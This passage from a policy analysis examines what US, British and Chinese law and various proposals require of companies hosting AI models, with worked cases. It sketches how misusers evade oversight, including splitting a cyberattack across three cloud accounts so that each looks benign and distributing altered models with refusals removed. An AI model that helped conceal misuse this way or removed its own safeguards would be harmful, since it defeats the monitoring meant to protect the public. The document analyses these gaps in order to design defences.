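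A hosting service that stores a file for a user does not commit the offence if it didn't know what the file was, or if it removed the file promptly after finding out. This resembles the EU's exemption, but ignoring a report can lead to prison. A managed service that chose and installed the model itself could not rely on the hosting exemption so easily, because no user gave it the file to store.

Previously, a repository that received such a report could not safely check it, because running the model could create an illegal image. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved organisations, including AI developers and child protection charities, legally test whether models can create such images. Repositories could send suspicious files to one of these organisations.

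The Online Safety Act 2023 covers less extreme cases. It applies to user-to-user services, where users can come across content that other users have uploaded, and it defines content to include "data of any description". Model weights fit that definition, so Hugging Face and Civitai are probably covered if they have enough British users. Since March 2025, such services have had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it and remove it swiftly when they learn of it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

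These duties again depend on whether the weights themselves are illegal. A model built to make child abuse images is now clearly illegal, but a LoRA of a celebrity may not be, even if most people download it to make pictures that British law forbids.

A managed service that sells model access to businesses mostly falls outside the Online Safety Act, because its customers can't see one another's content. The Act had a similar gap for chatbots that worked only one to one, and in February 2026 the government promised to apply the illegal content duties to all chatbots. This would directly affect companies that offer chatbots. It would affect the hosts supplying their models only if those companies asked for changes.

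### China

China makes distributors check AI services before offering them to the public. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-made text, images, audio and video, took effect in January 2023. They require app stores to verify that a service has completed any security assessment and registration it needs. If the service hasn't, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it.

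In China, the government decides what the developer has to show. Under separate rules on generative AI from August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had done so. Apps that only call an already registered model go through a simpler local registration.

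A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Microsoft's cards for Grok have no comparable pass mark. The limit on excessive refusals is sensible, but the standard's first category of harm is content that violates "core socialist values", so a model can fail for describing history accurately.

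App stores check that the paperwork exists, as an EU distributor checks for a CE mark, but don't repeat these tests. This costs little and is easy to enforce. Just before the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, Apple removed around a hundred ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store, telling developers that they lacked the necessary permits. Such checks keep out unregistered services but don't show whether a registered one has become worse since its assessment.

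China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, add another check. AI services must put a visible label on content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's data. When an app store reviews an app, it must ask whether the app generates content with AI and, if so, examine the developer's labelling materials. Social platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users when a post is, or may be, AI-made. Nobody may offer a tool for removing the labels. California's AB 853 has a similar aim, but it places the duty on repositories, and only when they know a model doesn't comply.

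None of these duties clearly covers a repository such as Alibaba's ModelScope, because a file of weights isn't an app. The rules apply more clearly to managed services. The generative AI rules count a company as a service provider even if it offers the service only through a programming interface, so a cloud company that sells model access to the Chinese public could need its own registration. When users break the law, a provider must also act against them, keep records and report them to the authorities. Neither American nor European law requires hosts to report misuse as broadly. China's rules show the danger of such a broad duty, because the crimes a host would have to report include political speech.

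### Who must do what

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Which hosts it reaches | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Section 230 | Repositories; managed services disputed | Nothing; it blocks many claims over other people's content | In force |
| US: Take It Down Act | Public forums for user content, possibly including repositories | Remove intimate images, but not models, within 48 hours of a valid request | Removal duty in force since May 2026 |
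| California: AB 853 | Repositories | Do not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California: AB 621 | Any host that keeps a deepfake pornography service running | Stop within 30 days of receiving evidence | In force since January 2026 |
| US: White House Accord | Google and five other signatories, apparently for their own models only | Safety team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
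| US: 2024 customer verification proposal | Companies that rent out machines | Verify foreign customers and report some AI training | Not adopted |
| Britain: image generator offence | Any host, with an exemption for storage without knowledge | Remove generators made for child abuse images promptly after learning of them | Enacted in 2026, with staggered start dates |
| Britain: Online Safety Act | Repositories with enough British users | Assess risks and remove illegal content | Illegal content duties in force since March 2025 |
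| China: deep synthesis rules | App stores | Check security assessment and registration before listing | In force since January 2023 |
| China: generative AI rules | Managed services open to the public | Register if influential, and act on and report illegal use | In force since August 2023 |
| China: labelling rules | App stores | Check an AI app's labelling materials before listing | In force since September 2025 |

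## Which new duties have been proposed, and would they work?

Most existing laws require a host to act only after someone reports illegal material, and few deal with misuse of a model that is itself legal. Since 2023, researchers, industry groups and legislators have proposed further duties, mostly for companies that rent out computing power or build models. A host that sells access to another company's finished model does neither, so many of the proposals would not cover it.

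### Treating cloud companies like banks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make cloud companies check their largest customers, much as banks check theirs. A cloud company would verify who these customers are, keep records, and report any who match a high-risk profile specified by the government. The government could also tell the company to refuse a customer. Microsoft, which would have to carry out these checks, had already suggested something similar.

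The checks would apply only above a certain number of calculations, set high enough to cover only companies training the most advanced models. Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip, so they could work out how many calculations a customer has run without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim also point out that a cloud company can cut off rented access at any time, while nobody can take back an exported chip.

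Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expand this idea into four roles for companies that supply computing power:

- As securers, they would protect models and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they would keep basic information about customers and their usage, which investigators could consult after an incident.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their usage matched what they had told regulators.
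- As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers that broke the rules.

According to the paper, much of this is already feasible. A cloud company can probably tell whether a large customer is training a model or running one, and estimate how many calculations the work used. It can't tell what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code or data. Closing an account is easy, but stopping one particular model on rented machines is not yet possible without similar access.

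Both papers leave out most of what a managed service does. Egan and Heim cover only computing used to train models. Heim and colleagues also cover computing used to run them, but exclude services that offer ready-made models. They say the four roles could help there too. Some of the roles would be easier for these services to perform. Amazon, for example, installed every model on Bedrock, so it knows which model a customer is using and can withdraw it.

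The computing threshold would be useless, however. Running a model takes roughly two calculations per weight for each token it writes. Suppose an attacker sends 500 prompts to a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, and each answer is 2,000 tokens long:

500 × 2,000 × 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^17 calculations

California's threshold for a frontier developer, 10^26 operations, is 500 million times higher. Because the amount of use reveals so little, a customer check for managed services would have to depend on which model the customer wants and which safeguards it wants removed.

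### Guidance written for hosts

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, says hosting services are "often overlooked" in discussions of open models. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) describes a workshop with GitHub that helped Partnership on AI develop its advice. GitHub is itself a host, so its involvement probably makes the recommendations for hosts more practical and less demanding.

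Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) advises hosts to monitor use directly when they run a model themselves. When people download models instead, hosts should watch for reports of abuse and make worrying models harder to find, particularly those altered to do harm. Penalties range from warnings to referral to the authorities. Hosts should also decide in advance what would make them stop offering a model, and consider publishing figures on violations.

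The guidance also suggests that hosts list the licences they are willing to enforce, leaving out those with vague terms. This would have helped Hugging Face when it disabled the Xi Jinping voice model under a broad clause in someone else's licence. Hosts could also review the documentation for some models before accepting an upload. Uploaders write the documentation, though, so a well-documented model for writing ransomware might do better in such a review than a harmless student project with no documentation.

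NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, divides hosts' work among three kinds of company. Compute providers would protect model weights, model hosting platforms would adopt terms of service and monitor for misuse, and distribution platforms such as app stores would add safeguards to models that people can run directly. Amazon's Bedrock arguably does all three. The draft gives each only a few lines because NIST wrote it mainly for developers.

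Its advice to developers may matter more to hosts. It recommends that developers ask the companies that distribute their models to monitor for misuse and share what they learn. Developers should also test whether their own detection works, and promise not to close the accounts of researchers who test models in good faith. If hosts made the same promise, it would be easier to compare refusals between them. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also starts with developers, asking them to enforce their usage policies when customers reach their models through another company.

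The developer of a closed model can make such monitoring a condition of sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable. The developer of an open-weight model can write conditions into its licence, but it may never find out who is breaking them. EU law already includes many of Gorwa and Veale's recommendations for repositories.

### What Congress is considering

The main AI safety bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), puts its regular duties on developers. They would have to publish safety reports on new frontier models and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess them at least every six months. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in September.

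The bill defines "deploy" broadly enough to cover Amazon selling Claude, but its duties fall on the company that trained the model. An outside assessor could demand Anthropic's records but would have no right to Amazon's. Like California's law, the bill would let members of the public report incidents. A host that wanted to report an incident involving another company's model would apparently have to do so as a member of the public.

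The bill's emergency powers could affect hosts. If a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its deployment, including through "particular means or channels of access". The order would bind the developer and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. That would probably cover a cloud company selling the model under contract, but it might not cover a host that had downloaded open weights and never dealt with the developer.

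Two proposals from Anthropic appear to give hosts no duties. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, lists five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He writes that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test those safeguards. This is incomplete for a model sold through a cloud company, because that company may also run filters, monitor accounts and choose customers.

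The other is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), registered evaluators would assess AI labs and their models, and the government could block a model's release or use only when the risk was imminent and very serious. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of the reported terms would require a host to act when it discovers misuse.

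### Three cases

The table applies the main proposals to three situations that hosts already face.

| Proposal | Closed frontier model on three clouds | Open-weight model at a small host | Safeguards-removed model in a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's customer checks | Miss people who only send prompts | Miss the host, unless it also trains large models | No effect on downloads |
| Heim and colleagues' four roles | Would need extending to ready-made models | The cloud behind the host could close its account, but not see which model it runs | No effect on downloads |
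| Partnership on AI's guidance | Each cloud monitors use | The host monitors use | The repository acts on reports and may review uploads |
| NIST's draft | The developer asks each cloud to monitor and share findings | The developer may not know the host exists | The repository sets terms and monitors for misuse |
| FRONTIER Act | An emergency order probably binds all three clouds | An order may not bind the host | An order may cover the altered model but not bind the repository |

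#### A closed model on three clouds

A criminal group could open accounts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and split a cyberattack among them, so that each account's prompts look like ordinary programming. To detect this, each host would need to know its customer's real identity and what the other two have seen. Heim and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a developer avoids a reporting threshold by dividing its training among several cloud companies. They suggest combining the companies' records in a standard format. To catch misuse, each host could send the model's developer a description of any suspicious technique and the customer's verified identity, and the developer could look for matches.

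Competitors may hesitate to share information about customers, partly because of competition law. Egan and Heim recommend that the US government publish guidance on what cloud companies may share. Checking identities would cost these hosts little compared with their sales, since they already bill their customers and could limit the stricter checks to the most capable models. Reading and acting on alerts would cost more, because most alerts are false alarms.

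The group can't download a closed model, so losing all three accounts would be a real setback. It could still steal another customer's key, set up a front company with genuine papers, or switch to an open-weight model that is some months behind. The proposals are most likely to work in this case because the developer and the hosts together control every legitimate way to use the model.

#### An open-weight model at a small host

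Suppose a company with ten employees rents machines from a large cloud provider and sells access to a powerful open-weight model. To follow Partnership on AI's guidance, it would have to monitor prompts and act on misuse. It should also run safety tests to learn how the model behaves with the company's own settings and filters, since the developer can't run those tests for it. If its traffic comes through a router, it would depend on the router to check customers.

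These tasks have fixed costs. Suppose two staff and some software cost $400,000 a year. That would be 10% of sales for a host that sells $4 million a year. A cloud company with annual sales of $100 billion could spend a hundred times as much, and it would still be only 0.04% of sales.

A banned customer could move to another host within minutes or download the weights. But a model with a trillion weights, about the size of Kimi K2, takes up around 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Partnership on AI says it is unclear how many people prefer cloud versions because they lack the hardware or expertise. Banned customers without the hardware would have to rent machines, and the cloud company could check their identities.

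If only one small host checked its customers, it would mainly lose business to the others. If all hosts of the same model had to make the same checks, a determined attacker would need to rent or buy machines, and many casual abusers would probably give up. Some would find a host abroad, so Heim and colleagues think several countries would need to adopt their scheme.

#### An altered model in a repository

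If someone uploaded a version of GLM-5.3 that no longer refuses anything, the company running the repository would need to know that the refusals are gone and that the model is capable enough to be dangerous. The model's page is not a reliable source for either fact.

Reviewing every upload would be expensive. Hugging Face grew from 300,000 models to more than 3 million in three years, or about 2,500 new models a day on average. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, which is only enough time to read the documentation, the site would need more than 50 people working eight-hour days, including weekends.

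A narrower review looks affordable. Spending an hour on each of the roughly 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" would take four people about a year. Uploaders would soon stop using the tags, so the repository would also have to look for altered copies of the most capable open-weight models and test each with a short set of harmful requests. The tests would take some expensive computing time, but only for the small share of models that could do the most damage.

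A determined user could keep an old copy, find one on another site, or alter the original model so that it no longer refuses requests. Partnership on AI concedes that penalties work better on people who upload models than on people who download them, because uploaders need an account. Making models harder to find would still discourage some people. Gorwa and Veale quote users who preferred Civitai to Hugging Face because its sample pictures let them see at a glance what each model could do.

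If GLM-5.3 were large enough to fall under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against it would normally cover altered versions too. But the order might not bind Hugging Face, which had no part in Z.ai's release or in the alteration. Congress could fix this by letting the Secretary of Commerce serve an order directly on anyone who hosts the model.

### Costs and side effects

One objection to all these duties is that customers would lose confidentiality. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a few large companies, and that privacy law mostly protects people, not businesses. That answer works for a company training a model on rented machines, but not for the insurer's assistant, because its prompts are full of policyholders' personal details.

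Managed services would do better to start with checks that don't involve reading customers' prompts, such as verifying identity and watching for sudden changes in use. Heim and colleagues would reserve continuous checks for riskier activities and use spot checks for the rest. They also propose that cloud companies should usually keep their records private and hand them over only when the law requires it. This would limit how much a government could learn about who uses which model, but hosts would still hold more information that a hacker could steal.

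The fixed costs of complying with new duties could drive customers from small hosts to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Heim and colleagues expect their own proposal to have little effect on competition, because it targets customers whose computing costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That reasoning doesn't apply to rules for managed services, which small companies also run. Regulators could reduce the costs by providing standard tests and letting hosts share identity checks.

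A host that can be fined for keeping a dangerous model, but not for removing a harmless one, will remove too many models. Partnership on AI warns that reviews before upload would be hard on people who publish many unfinished versions, and could turn a neutral platform into a publisher. It recommends making the review criteria public. Lawmakers could also judge a repository by whether it followed a reasonable procedure rather than whether it got every decision right, and let it restrict access to a model while it investigates.

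Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and all three also sell their own models. A host might be lenient with a developer it partly owns, or use a safety rule to delay a rival's release. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, so Amazon could not audit Anthropic under the bill. The same conflict would make Amazon a poor judge of whether Claude is safe enough to sell. Amazon could still supply evidence about how customers use Claude, if someone independent could check it. Any rule for other companies' models should also apply to the host's own, because otherwise it would reward hosts for selling only their own models.

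Scaling duties to a host's size would address the complaint about cost, but attackers could then turn to small hosts, where the duties would be lightest. A ten-person company can run the same open-weight model as Microsoft. It makes more sense to scale duties to how much control the host has and what the model can do. A company that runs a model would have to monitor it, and one that only stores files would have to review the riskiest files and respond to reports. Both would have lighter duties for models too weak to do much harm. A small host could avoid the most expensive duties by not offering the most dangerous models, but if it did offer them, it would have to meet the same standard as any other host.
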